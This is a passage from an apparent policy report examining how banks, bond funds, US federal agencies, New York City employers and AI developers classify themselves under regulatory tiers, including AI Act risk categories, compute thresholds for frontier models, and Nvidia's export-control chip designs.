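Part of the difficulty is deciding which users to count. The platform rules don't cover private messaging, so only people who use public features such as channels count. WhatsApp, which has a similar feature, reported about 46.8 million users for it in early 2025, and the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026. The Commission had still not designated Telegram by then.

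Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023. The Commission designated it that December anyway, along with two other adult sites, XVideos and Stripchat, after concluding from its own investigation that all three had passed 45 million. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, disputed the count and challenged the decision in court. Stripchat left the tier in 2025 after its user numbers had stayed below the threshold for a year.

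Honest user counts can differ widely. One person with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and a site whose visitors don't log in can only estimate how many people use it. Without an agreed count, neither the Telegram nor the Pornhub case shows that a platform lowered its figure to escape the tier.

The courts have limited one way for companies to report fewer users. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that only customers who saw goods from outside sellers should count. In September 2025, the EU's General Court let the Commission count all 83 million of Zalando's users because the company couldn't show which of them had seen those goods.

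### Whether bias grew with the stakes

Banks understated their risk more when they gained more from doing so. Begley and colleagues found that in the last quarter of 2008, when new capital was scarce and expensive just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more in other quarters. The association between lower equity and more exceptions was also more than twice as strong at banks with large trading operations, and nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%. The estimate for late 2008 rests on a single quarter, but the other two comparisons show the same pattern.

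Behn and colleagues found that the banks in Germany with the least capital reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm. Banks with capital ratios above 16.7% instead reported estimates that were too high. Banks also underreported less when they earned more of their income from activities other than lending.

They got an even larger difference by sorting loans by reported risk. Under the capital formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on the safest loans. Banks gave the safest quarter of loans an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted, about nine times the estimate. In the riskiest quarter, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Sorting by the banks' own estimates exaggerates this contrast, because loans with mistakenly low estimates land in the "safest" group.

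Plosser and Santos found the opposite for US loans. Banks with little capital lowered their estimates more for risky borrowers, which the researchers explained with the same formula, because a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save a given amount. Since the same incentive can explain both results, this comparison is a weak test of it. Their other comparisons are clearer. Low capital was more strongly linked to low estimates for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more. The link was weaker for companies listed on the stock market, about which regulators can easily find other information. So the bias depended on how easily regulators could check a bank's estimates as well as on how much the bank could gain.

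Bond funds' incentives changed in August 2010, when Morningstar adopted a scoring system that penalised risky bonds much more heavily. Under the old system, a fund with 95% of its assets in AAA bonds and 5% in B bonds scored 2.25, safer than the 3 scored by a fund with only AA bonds. Under the new system, it scores about 2.5, more than four times the AA fund's 0.56. Chen and colleagues found 9 misclassified cases in 2009 and 307 in 2011, counting a fund once for each quarter it was misclassified.

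Some of that jump would have happened even if funds had not responded to the incentive. A fund that had always left a few risky bonds out of its survey would have been classified correctly under the old scores but misclassified under the new ones. To separate this effect from a response to the incentive, researchers would have to compare the gap between reported and actual holdings before and after the scores changed. Better evidence that incentives mattered is that funds tended to start misclassifying after poor returns, when managers had more need to look good.

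## Self-assigned AI tiers in US agencies, hiring and company trials

Outsiders can check decades of records from banks and bond funds, but only a few years of records on AI tiers. Most of the AI records come from US federal agencies, which decide for themselves which of their AI uses belong in the stricter tier. New York City's hiring law adds evidence about employers, and some European studies show how hard people find it to classify a system. Independent labels are rare in this evidence, so it is easier to see which tiers people chose than whether they chose correctly.

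### The federal "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets the federal rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, credit or government services.

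OMB doesn't define "a principal basis", but the "a" suggests that an output can qualify even if the decision has other main grounds. OMB also allows for a high-impact finding with or without human oversight, so leaving the final decision to a person doesn't rule one out.

OMB presumes AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use, such as screening job applicants, detecting fraud in government services and forecasting crime. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer can overturn the decision at any time, but also has to promote AI in the agency, and so may be reluctant to reject a weak claim.

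The presumption also has a gap, because OMB applies it only to AI in those categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency that thinks its tool does not meet this condition could decide that the presumption does not apply and report the tool as not high-impact without any written determination. The AI Act has a similar gap for providers that place their systems outside Annex III.

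If a use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews and an official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the AI for harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
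- let users and the public give feedback.

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to meet its requirements for high-impact AI, and told them to stop using any that did not comply by then. Small, short pilots are exempt if approved by the agency's chief AI officer, who can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

OMB set no fine for choosing the wrong tier, so an agency that underreports can expect little more than embarrassment if an inspector or a journalist notices. Underreporting saves the agency staff time and lets it avoid having to switch off a tool it relies on.

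### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses (12.3%) high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, under the Biden administration's rules, they flagged 351 uses (16.5%) as affecting people's rights or safety.

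The lower share is weak evidence of underreporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The definition also changed. The Biden rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new definition requires the AI to be a principal basis for a decision, which can exclude tools that only influence it.

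Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed was high-impact but then determined was not. That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, thinks the phrase "principal basis" may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She finds it much easier to tell whether AI plays any part in a decision.

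The agencies may have classified many of the 110 cases correctly, because OMB's categories are broad and OMB expected exceptions. NASA, for example, said it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact and decided after a thorough assessment that they didn't meet the criteria. Someone outside the agencies would have to examine the cases to find out how many are wrong, and nobody seems to have published such a check.

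Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Eight others gained the label. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the 32 include machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. A triage tool can determine which threat an agent reads first, even if it is never the stated ground for a decision.

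If the rule had stayed the same and officials had changed their classifications at random, about as many uses would have moved up as down, and a split of 32 to 8 would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the narrower definition would by itself move uses down, and some of the moves probably weren't independent, since one office may have reclassified several tools together.

The comparison also misses a lot. About 40% of the uses flagged in 2024 had no match in 2025, because agencies had renamed them, retired them or left them out. The 32 wouldn't include a tool that an agency renamed and moved to a lower tier at the same time, or one that an agency wrongly placed in the low tier in both years.

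Most uses kept their label, perhaps partly because it placed little burden on agencies. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency that can leave the forms unfinished has less reason to claim a lower tier. That should have changed in April 2026, when agencies had to comply or switch the tool off.

### Reclassifications around the April 2026 deadline

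FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had lowered a tool's tier or changed its status, so the requirements no longer applied to it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. The inventory contained similar changes, which FedScoop examined one by one in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

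| Agency and use | Change | Agency's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Environmental Protection Agency: records management system | High-impact to not high-impact | Only that it was checking all its AI uses |
| Veterans Affairs: four uses | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | Only that it had complied with the rules |
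| DHS, border agency: identity app for travellers | High-impact to presumed but determined not | None |
| DHS: search of a visa applicant database | High-impact to presumed but determined not | It is a search function, not a principal basis for any decision |
| DHS, immigration enforcement: licence plate reader | Deployed to pilot | None |
| DHS, airport security: "Answer Engine" screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but it described the safeguards |

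The Energy Department's changes may have an innocent explanation. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant and may never have belonged in the high tier. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code among the everyday uses that agencies can report collectively. A cautious official could have put the assistant in the high tier at first, then corrected the mistake when the deadline prompted a review. Copilot Studio is less clear, because staff can use it to build their own AI agents, and the right tier depends on what they build.

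The border agency had answered the safeguard questions for its identity app, then deleted the answers when it lowered the app's tier. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry. But OMB requires those answers only for deployed high-impact uses, so the agency may have been following the form. The agency also had less to gain from a lower tier because it had already done much of the work.

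The licence plate reader fits a strategic explanation better. The immigration agency had been using the tool since September 2025 and had marked every safeguard as "in progress". Calling the tool a pilot freed the agency from most of the unfinished work. The new label could still reflect a real change if the agency reduced the tool to a small trial, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did.

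The same agency listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then corrected the entry to show the tool had been in use since June 2025. A false status has the same effect as a false tier, because the safeguard questions cover only deployed tools. The original entry could have been misreporting or poor record-keeping.

DHS also retired some high-impact tools. One had scored noncitizens since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending, and another had screened job applicants' résumés since January 2026. DHS didn't give a reason. If it dropped them because of the duties, that was a real response and arguably what OMB wanted, but Wirtschafter guessed that the scoring tool hadn't been much help.

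Agencies could also label an AI use high-impact and still not meet the requirements. When FedScoop checked, NASA hadn't completed an independent review of its one high-impact use, and the Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact tool didn't yet meet every requirement. Several large departments hadn't updated their inventories. A count of wrong tiers would therefore understate how many AI uses lack the required safeguards.

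### A disputed tier at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran a pilot that used software from the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers told the staff of the agency's independent inspector general that this wasn't a high-impact use, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general concluded in September that it was. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory.

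The inspector general seems to have the better argument, because OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud in government services is high-impact. The managers would have to show that staff reach their own conclusions about each loan. The SBA (2026) announced in July that it was formalising the pilot and moving to a new phase of deployment, which will also make it harder to claim the exemption for small, short trials.

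Even so, this may have been an honest mistake. The inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, found that the SBA published no AI inventory until March 2026, and that officials couldn't work out why. An agency with such poor records could easily choose the wrong tier without meaning to. The SBA accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

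### Agencies that may have been too cautious

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, described the opposite mistake in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post from August 2026. It said agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard. Some had assumed that any use of AI in hiring counted as high-impact.

OPM interprets the standard in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). In its view, AI that drafts job announcements, summarises applications or even ranks candidates is typically not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the record and can justify the decision from it. If officials in practice only sign off on what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

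This makes the tier depend on how carefully people work, which is hard to see from an inventory. An official with 400 applications and a ranked list may intend to read every file but read only the top twenty. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter, and under them a CV-ranking program stays in the high-risk tier even if a human reviewer is added.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions, but told FedScoop's Madison Alder that a tool can have a large effect on who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. OPM also has an interest in the question, since it wants agencies to hire faster and is adding AI to the hiring software it offers them. It didn't say how many agencies were being cautious, so its claim is only an impression. The claim is plausible, though, because an official risks some wasted work by putting a harmless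 tool in the high tier, but may have to explain to Congress why a harmful one was put in the low tier.

The memo will also complicate later comparisons, because agencies that follow OPM's advice will report fewer high-impact hiring tools for 2026 even if no agency is underreporting.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races.

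The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score slightly less weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides it isn't covered.

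For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

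A missing audit doesn't prove that an individual employer is evading the law, even though these figures look like mass evasion. The employer may not use such a tool, or may give it too little weight to be covered. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

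Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers used a tool the law covers, so the compliance rate is unclear. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but only 7% if 200 did.

Only 26 employers answered the researchers' survey, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

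Employers have a reason to prefer that reading, since a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market do fall below it, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Some employers therefore seem to have accepted that the law applied to them but hidden the result.

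In a longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits up to November 2024, but found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies (*Auditing the Audits*). More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap between 2% and 98% isn't a measure of evasion either, because much of that software may not score anyone.

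The city's inspectors also missed problems in the audits that employers did post. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement. The city had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

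If all 17 problems were real, the city recognised only about 6% of them, which weakens deterrence. One company may account for several problems, so the result doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law. The review covered companies that had posted an audit, so it doesn't show how many employers wrongly exempted themselves.

Enforcement of the law depends on complaints, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool the employer never mentioned. The city has agreed to improve how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

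City agencies also self-report which AI tools they use, and some of the risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State (2026).

### How hard it is to classify a system honestly

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested how well practitioners could apply the EU AI Act's risk tiers without a lawyer. They built a web tool that led users to a risk level through up to eleven questions, with definitions, examples and links to the law. The participants were 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff.

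First, 11 people each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched over a shared screen. The researchers wrote their observations up as statements and asked all 11 whether they agreed. Then 67 other people used the tool alone and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The tool logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

Participants had trouble understanding the Act's legal definitions and what it covers. Clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. Confusion about scope matters because the first questions determine whether the Act applies at all. For example, users have to say whether their software infers its answers or only follows fixed rules. Someone who gets this wrong may conclude that the system has no tier.

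The trial shows that honest error is a realistic explanation for wrong tiers, even at a large company with technical staff. It doesn't show how often wrong tiers are strategic. The researchers focused on what makes classification easier rather than on accuracy, and they didn't vary the consequences of a high-risk answer. Employees who volunteer for a study of an official company tool may also be more careful than a product manager trying to meet a launch date.

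Specialists also have trouble classifying AI systems. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify more than 100 systems that companies use. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

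The 40% figure is probably too high for the current law. The survey used drafts of the Act, and appliedAI hoped to persuade legislators to write more precise rules. The related appliedAI Institute says in the notes to its *Risk Classification Database* that some cases were unclear only because it had too little information about the system, and that the 2023 analysis didn't consider the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption could settle some unclear cases and create others.

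A newer study of German startups, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, left fewer cases unclassified. The institute rated 142 of 628 startups as high-risk and couldn't conclusively classify another 69, or 11%. Between 23% and 34% of the startups are therefore high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases turn out. A false low tier would be easiest to defend in that unclear group, since even a neutral expert couldn't say it was wrong.

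### Separating honest from strategic error

Strategic errors should lean towards the low tier and become more common as the high tier gets more burdensome, while honest errors need not do either. To use this as a test, researchers have to compare the error rate within each tier rather than the number of errors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems belong in the high tier and 800 in the low one, and that people honestly misjudge 10% of each group. They would place 20 systems too low and 80 too high, simply because more systems belong in the low tier.

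A tendency towards the low tier doesn't prove strategic underreporting either, because someone who has never heard of the rule does nothing, which has the same effect as choosing the low tier. The effect of cost on tier choice is more informative.

| Cause of error | High-risk systems placed too low | Low-risk systems placed too high | Likely effect of a costlier high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing definitions | Some | Some | Little change |
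| Not knowing the rule | Many | None | Fewer placed too low, if the cost draws attention to the rule |
| Excessive caution | Few | Many | Fewer placed too high |
| Saving costs | Many | Few | More placed too low |

When the high tier becomes more expensive, the number of systems in it can fall because agencies remove tools they had placed there out of excessive caution, or because they remove high-risk tools to save costs. To distinguish the two, researchers need independent labels that identify the high-risk systems, and then have to measure how many of those the agencies placed too low.

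Suppose agencies assign too low a tier to 10% of truly high-risk systems when the duties cost $5,000, and to 25% when they cost $50,000. If the systems are equally easy to classify, the extra 15 percentage points are probably strategic. That condition is important because expensive duties often apply to complicated systems, which people misjudge more often. A study would need independent labels for roughly 100 high-risk systems in each cost group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

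The existing data fall far short of that. The April 2026 deadline is the closest thing to a test, because it made the high tier more burdensome while OMB's definition stayed the same. Some downgrades followed, as we would expect if agencies were underreporting strategically. But only a handful of cases are documented, and the evidence is mixed. The office assistant probably never belonged in the high tier, the border agency had already documented its safeguards, and one tool moved to a higher tier. The licence plate reader is the clearest case of an agency avoiding unfinished work, but that agency changed the tool's status rather than its tier.

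Researchers could use the public inventories to check whether deployed tools with missing safeguards lost the high-impact label more often around the deadline than tools with complete safeguards. A large difference would suggest that agencies were avoiding work, because corrections of honest mistakes shouldn't depend much on whether safeguards were missing.

A cleaner experiment could use Schnitzer and colleagues' web tool to show practitioners the same written descriptions of AI systems, with half the practitioners told that a high-risk answer would delay their product by six months. Both groups would face the same confusing definitions, so if the group warned of a delay chose the low tier more often, the warning must have influenced their answers.

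## AI developers near compute thresholds and self-declared capability levels

The oversight tier of the largest AI models depends mostly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, whereas a hiring tool's tier depends on a description. The EU, California and New York attach extra duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. Developers calculate their own training compute. They also rate how dangerous their own models' capabilities are and choose safeguards to match.

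### How developers count training compute

Training runs text or other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI models, gives two ways to count the operations. The first uses the model's design:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), with two to process the token and four to correct the model afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations.

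The second method uses the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. Suppose 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, run for 52 days. At 40% utilisation they perform 9 × 10^24 operations, and at 50% they perform 1.1 × 10^25. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so the tier depends on utilisation, which the developer can measure but an outsider has to guess.

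The two counts can also differ in what they include. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must include the main training run ("pre-training"), synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They may use either method if they keep records of it and the error is within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A provider whose true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 could seemingly estimate 8.4 × 10^24 within that margin. It could also pick whichever method gives the lower estimate, much as banks with little capital chose less conservative risk models.

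In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that there was no standard way to measure compute and recommended counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% and that other companies often repeat it on the same model. Legislators have mostly chosen to count more than pre-training. Capability can also rise without a matching rise in counted compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, an exceptionally large model, wasn't judged markedly better than some smaller ones.

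### The legal thresholds

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | Compute figure reported to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | Yes, if the model passes the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Not required |

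*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as amended, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". That puts it in the tier for systemic risk, where the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this tier because of its capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

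Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue with its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can also place a model in that tier without having been notified about it.

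A provider that calculates its training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify. But the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to document the compute they used, and the AI Office can request these documents. The Office's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties. The Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

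California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. All developers above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law's civil penalties apply only to these higher-revenue developers.

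New York originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the governor signed it on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and can be fined $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information. A developer that decides it isn't large files nothing, so the register has the same gap as the EU database of exempt systems.

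Revenue is harder to understate than compute, because companies also report it to auditors, investors and tax offices. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from escaping the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary, as some US companies did with their riskiest polluting activities. A developer with $600 million in revenue would have to give up $100 million of sales to avoid publishing a framework, so only companies very close to the threshold have much reason to cut sales.

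### Whether models cluster below the thresholds

A developer just above a compute threshold can get below it with a small cut in compute. Reducing a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24, for example, is a 10% cut. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate 10% is less than four weeks of growth. Heim and Koessler call compute hard to circumvent because a model trained with less of it will generally be less capable. This is a good argument about large cuts, but it is weak when a developer needs only a small one to get below the threshold.

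The leading companies would have to cut their training compute by a very large amount to avoid the tier. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU threshold and five times the American one. Avoidance is therefore more likely among companies behind the frontier, or for a leading company's smaller models.

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly announced models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, nine are below 2 × 10^25, and six of those are at 1.2 × 10^25 or less. Another 22 models are probably below this threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it. Epoch AI searched for models above the threshold, so the list can't show whether unusually many fall just below it.

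The estimates are also too uncertain to classify models near the threshold reliably. When developers publish little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One model that had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch AI listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

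Even exact figures would give a bunching test little power. If models were as common just below 10^25 as just above it, about three would fall less than 20% below the threshold. A researcher would have to find at least seven there for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If avoidance doubled the expected number to six, the researcher would still find seven or more only about 40% of the time.

Errors in the estimates make this much worse. Epoch AI's most reliable records are accurate to within a factor of three, with 90% confidence. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that really used 9 × 10^24 operations has only about a 13% chance of being estimated within that 20% band. Most of the models in a real cluster would therefore appear outside it.

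Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the count of more than 30 models to June 2025, before the EU duties began that August. The list is therefore more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as evidence of avoidance, although developers could have anticipated the duties.

Only two models on the list, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its two more extreme scenarios.

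A test should become more feasible as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Researchers would still need developers' own figures for models on both sides of the threshold. The AI Office could collect these for the EU, since it can also request documentation for models below the threshold.

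### Checking reported compute against outside records

Many developers rent their chips, so another company has a record of how much computing they used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute capacity. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the chip type can convert chip-hours into operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

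In the earlier example, the cloud company's bill would show 6.24 million chip-hours. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that is between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so nobody could tell from the bill whether the developer had passed 10^25. A much larger lie would be easier to detect, because a claim of 9 × 10^24 operations would be hard to believe if the bill showed 60 million chip-hours for the same run.

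A bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models, run experiments and answer users' questions, so total usage is only an upper limit on what one model's training could have taken. An auditor would need the developer's training logs to separate these uses. If the developer rents from several companies, the auditor would also have to combine their records, which is why Egan and Heim call for cloud companies to work together.

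Cloud companies aren't always disinterested either. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so both the cloud company and the developer may prefer to leave compute use unreported. Google and Meta also train models on their own chips, so the only usage records may be internal. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could keep the same records as cloud providers.

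*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews stronger checks that researchers have proposed for international agreements. One is to rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the same result. That could catch a false declaration, but not an undeclared run. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. The paper cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. The 5,000 chips in the example could be in a smaller data centre and still complete a run near the EU threshold in under two months.

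### Nvidia's chips for China

US export controls provide the clearest case of AI hardware designed around a regulatory threshold. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China AI chips that had both a processing score above 4,800 and a speed above 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

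Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so the company made versions for China with slower connections. The department ended this workaround in October 2023 by dropping the connection limit, so that a score of 4,800 alone required a licence. It also set lower limits for chips that packed a lot of processing into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score was just below the lower limit of 2,400.

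| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed, GB per second | Limit it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | None |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 600 GB per second |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | None |
| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 | 600 GB per second |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | Score of 2,400 |

The H20 also stayed under a limit on density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Its density was about 2.9, and the limit for a chip with its score was 3.2.

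Nvidia responded lawfully by changing the product itself, and it published specifications that buyers could test. But the H20 was weak only on what the rule measured. It read memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers users. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, this time citing memory and connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

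The government later changed course, saying in July 2025 that it would license the H20. In January 2026, the Commerce Department opened case-by-case review to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. This made the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, eligible for case-by-case review.

A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations would be responding the same way. But outsiders can't tell from a finished model how much compute went into it, whereas they can measure a chip on a test bench.

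### Capability levels that developers declare

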